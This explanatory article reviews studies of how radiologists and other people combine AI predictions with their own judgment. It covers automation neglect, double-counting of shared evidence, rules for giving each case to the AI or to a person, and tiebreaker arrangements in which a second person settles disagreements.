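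The right multiplier can be below 1. Suppose 10% of patients have some other condition, and the AI gives a patient a 30% probability of having it. Taken alone, this multiplies the odds by almost 4. But suppose the radiologist has seen a suspicious shadow and already thinks the probability is 40%. If the AI usually gives 60% or more when such a shadow is real disease, then 30% is evidence against the disease. The radiologist might be right to halve the odds, which would lower the estimate to 25%.

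### Two errors that sometimes cancel

Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' behaviour with this formula:

*log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)*

Someone who updates correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The best fit to the radiologists' answers had *b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88 and a likelihood ratio that ignored the overlap. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight, which the paper calls "automation neglect", and treated its evidence as independent of their own.

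In the 2% example, a radiologist with these weights would end up at about 20%, close to the correct 23%. They overestimate the AI's multiplier as 10 instead of 3, but give it so little weight that it multiplies the odds by only 1.8. In the example with the suspicious shadow, the errors don't cancel, because the radiologist moves in the wrong direction and would end up at about 50% when the correct answer is 25%.

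Giving the AI too little weight can't do harm by itself, since someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the correct answer. Ignoring the overlap can. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by sorting the radiologists' judgments according to what the overlap implied:

| What ignoring the overlap would do | Share of judgments | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
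| Move the estimate the right way, without overshooting | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Move it the right way, possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Move it the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 points |

The weighted average of these changes is about +0.2 points, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference overall. The pattern is good evidence for the double-counting explanation, because underweighting alone would have reduced the error in all three rows. The exact values of *b* and *d* are less certain, because the researchers had to estimate the correct answers with a machine-learning model trained on the experiment's own data. Other versions of the analysis put *b* as high as 0.53.

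Radiologists also gave an AI too little weight in a smaller study with a better reference standard. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, had eight radiologists look for prostate cancer on 75 MRI scans of patients whose biopsy results were known. The radiologists were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% after seeing the AI's prediction, while the AI was right 69.3% of the time. At least a month later, the researchers showed them these scores and gave them 100 scans with the AI's prediction visible from the start. The radiologists were right on 69.6% and the AI on 76.0%, so they were still less accurate than the AI even after learning that it had outperformed them. Unlike in the chest X-ray experiment, assistance improved accuracy on average.

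### Assigning each case to a person or the AI

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital could stop asking them to combine it. Agarwal and colleagues simulated a rule that looks at the AI's prediction and then gives the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who can see the prediction. It chooses whichever has the lowest expected cost:

*cost = price of a missed diagnosis × expected errors + price of the radiologist's time*

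The researchers counted a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, based on the radiologists' own treatment decisions, and valued the radiologist's time at $10 a case. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more of the cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

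Having a radiologist read the X-ray with the AI's prediction is rarely the best choice. When the AI is confident that the condition is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction. When it is unsure, radiologists do worse with its prediction than without it. The most accurate way of assigning cases would make fewer errors than having radiologists read everything, and would save about $4.90 of their time per case.

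This is an argument for working around the radiologists' mistakes, and it would be much weaker if training could fix them. In the same simulation, people who updated correctly would see the AI's prediction in most of the cases they handled.

The savings would probably be smaller in a real hospital. The simulation deals with one condition at a time, but a radiologist would still have to read an X-ray if the AI was confident about the lungs and unsure about the heart. The rule would also change how common each condition is among the cases radiologists see, which could shift their thresholds. Nobody would check the cases the AI cleared by itself, so radiologists would need to read a random sample of them to learn how many diagnoses the AI was missing.

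### A tiebreaker instead of advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes the "hybrid confirmation tree", a different way to keep people from misusing an AI's advice. A person and an AI judge each item separately. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the item, also without the AI's advice, and that verdict is final.

In the 100,000-item example, the person and the AI both flag 360 of the 500 defective items and disagree about 130. A second person with the same 80% sensitivity would flag 104 of those 130, bringing the defects caught to 464. The person and the AI both flag 149 sound items and disagree about 7,662. The second person would flag 3% of those 7,662, bringing the false alarms to 379. The second person only needs to inspect the items the first person and the AI disagree about, which are 7.8% of the total.

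These figures assume that all three make independent errors. The lower half of the table uses the earlier example of shared errors, in which half of the defects are hard to find and all the false alarms come from one tenth of the sound items:

| Arrangement | Found | False alarms | Cost if a miss = 10 | Cost if a miss = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | | | | |
| Both must flag | 360 | 149 | 1,549 | 28,149 |
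| Either may flag | 490 | 7,811 | 7,911 | 9,811 |
| Confirmation tree | 464 | 379 | 739 | 7,579 |
| **Shared errors** | | | | |
| Both must flag | 370 | 1,493 | 2,793 | 27,493 |
| Either may flag | 480 | 6,467 | 6,667 | 10,467 |
| Confirmation tree | 436 | 2,985 | 3,625 | 15,785 |

With independent errors, the tree is the best arrangement whenever a miss is between about 2 and 286 times as bad as a false alarm. With shared errors, the range shrinks to between 23 and 79. The tree then produces 2,985 false alarms, the same number as one person working alone. The second person tends to be fooled by the same scratches and awkward welds as the first, so the second opinion helps much less.

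Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets containing about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopy images, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrests. The researchers simulated the tree by combining answers that people had given without AI in every possible pair, then compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

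The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Sensitivity was higher in every dataset, but specificity was higher in only half of them. The tree also used more labour, because a second person had to judge between 22% and 49% of cases, far more than in the 100,000-item example. It did best with a skilled tiebreaker. With one of the weaker performers as tiebreaker, it did 1 to 3 points worse than simply giving people the AI's advice.

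Berger and colleagues explain the gain by treating advice-taking as a detection task. A "hit" means following the AI when it disagrees with you and is right, and a "false alarm" means following it when it disagrees and is wrong. People who received advice had a hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. They were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they rejected too much advice overall, given that the AI was right 77% of the time.

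The tiebreakers never saw the AI's verdict, but we can count their agreements with it in the same way. They agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.48, compared with 0.43 for the people who took advice. So the tree seems to do better mainly because tiebreakers agree with the AI more often, and only slightly because they are better at recognising when it is right.

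The average rates imply that the tree is right about 77% of the time, the same as the AI alone, so the people may not be adding anything. This is a rough calculation, and the result varied between datasets. The tree increased people's lead in datasets where, with advice, they were already beating the AI, and narrowed the gap where they were behind.

The tiebreakers' results also show how much people share errors with an AI. The averages imply that people without AI were right about 69% of the time. If the tiebreakers' errors were independent of everyone else's, they would have rejected the AI's wrong answers about that often, but they did so only 47% of the time.

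A tiebreaker in the tree doesn't see the AI's marks, unlike the English readers who arbitrated on mammograms. The tiebreaker therefore can't dismiss the AI's flag out of distrust, but also gets no help from it in finding a subtle cancer.

### When the AI alone does better

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a mathematical account of when an AI should advise a person and when it should replace them. In their model, the person and the AI each draw on some of the same pool of clues to estimate an unknown quantity. The person updates correctly except for treating the AI's clues as independent of their own. The average squared errors are:

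*person alone: 1 / (P + H)*

*AI alone: 1 / (P + A)*

*person with AI: 1 / T + 2λA / T², where T = P + H + A*

*P* is the strength of what everyone knows beforehand, *H* is the strength of the person's evidence, and *A* is the strength of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

Suppose *P*, *H* and *A* are all 1, so the person and the AI are equally good and each has an error of 0.50 alone. With an overlap of 25%, the person's error falls to 0.39 with the AI's advice. With an overlap of 80%, it rises to 0.51. Someone who allowed for the 80% overlap would have an error of 0.47, so the advice still contains useful information.

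If *P* and *H* stay at 1 while the AI improves, the best choice changes as follows:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | *A* below 2.6 | *A* above 2.6 |
| 60% | *A* below 0.4 | *A* from 0.4 to 1.2 | *A* above 1.2 |
| 80% | *A* below 1 | Never | *A* above 1 |

When the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, even a weak AI helps, and it should work alone only once it is much better than the person. If the overlap is large, the AI should never advise, however good it is. The overlap was probably large in the chest X-ray experiment, because the radiologist could also see everything the AI used.

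In this model, a sufficiently good AI always does better alone, but only because the person never learns to use it properly. Someone who updated correctly would never do worse than the AI. Amin and colleagues also leave out underweighting, which would reduce the harm from double-counting, as it does in the 2% example. The thresholds in the table are therefore only illustrative, and a hospital could not apply them.

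### Some readers gain and others lose

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment across 15 conditions and found that 48% became more accurate with the AI. The effect ranged from a 1.3-point increase in average error to a 1.4-point reduction, a substantial range given that the radiologists' average errors without AI ran from 6 to 14 points.

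Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI. Nor did skill without the AI, although it can appear to if the same readings are used to measure both skill and improvement. A radiologist who has bad luck on the cases they read without AI will look less skilled and also appear to improve more with it. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, and the apparent relationship disappeared.

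Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and found a more complicated pattern. Across the 15 conditions, average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Martin compared each radiologist's gain from AI with their accuracy and with their calibration, or how close their average confidence was to their actual accuracy. Someone who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time is off by five percentage points.

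Less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar calibration (0.7 percentage points per standard deviation), and better-calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy (0.5 points). The second result makes sense because people who know how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to defer. But it was not significant in some of Martin's other analyses, including one that gave every radiologist equal weight, so it is too weak a basis for deciding who should get an AI. Yu and colleagues suggest first testing each radiologist with the AI on a realistic set of cases.

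The size of the AI's error was a clearer predictor of how radiologists' error changed. Their error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, and rose by 17 points when it was off by more than 80. Errors that large were very rare, but radiologists did not reliably recognise them.

Radiologists in hospitals also differ in how often they override an AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied an AI that looks for blood clots and found that women were six percentage points less likely than men to override it. Radiologists in that study rejected fewer of the AI's findings over time, so the low weight that radiologists gave CheXpert in a short experiment may not last in regular use.

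### What the person knows and the AI doesn't

The best reason to keep a person involved is that they may have information the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely. CheXpert had only the image, so it could not use this information. In the terms of Amin and colleagues' model, a person who contributes the patient's history overlaps less with the AI than one who rereads the same image.

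The experiment supports this only modestly. The history reduced error by 4%, and it did not help radiologists use the AI significantly better. The argument would also weaken if developers gave an AI the same notes, though Agarwal and colleagues say that training an AI on the notes is hard because of privacy rules and the work of removing patients' details.

But the radiologists did know something useful that the AI did not. Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine the AI's prediction with the estimate a radiologist had made from the X-ray and the patient's history without seeing that prediction. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.85 for the AI alone to 0.88. A hospital could do the same by asking radiologists for a probability and using software to combine it with the AI's. The researchers warn that radiologists might respond strategically, for example by exaggerating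 their estimates to get the result they wanted.
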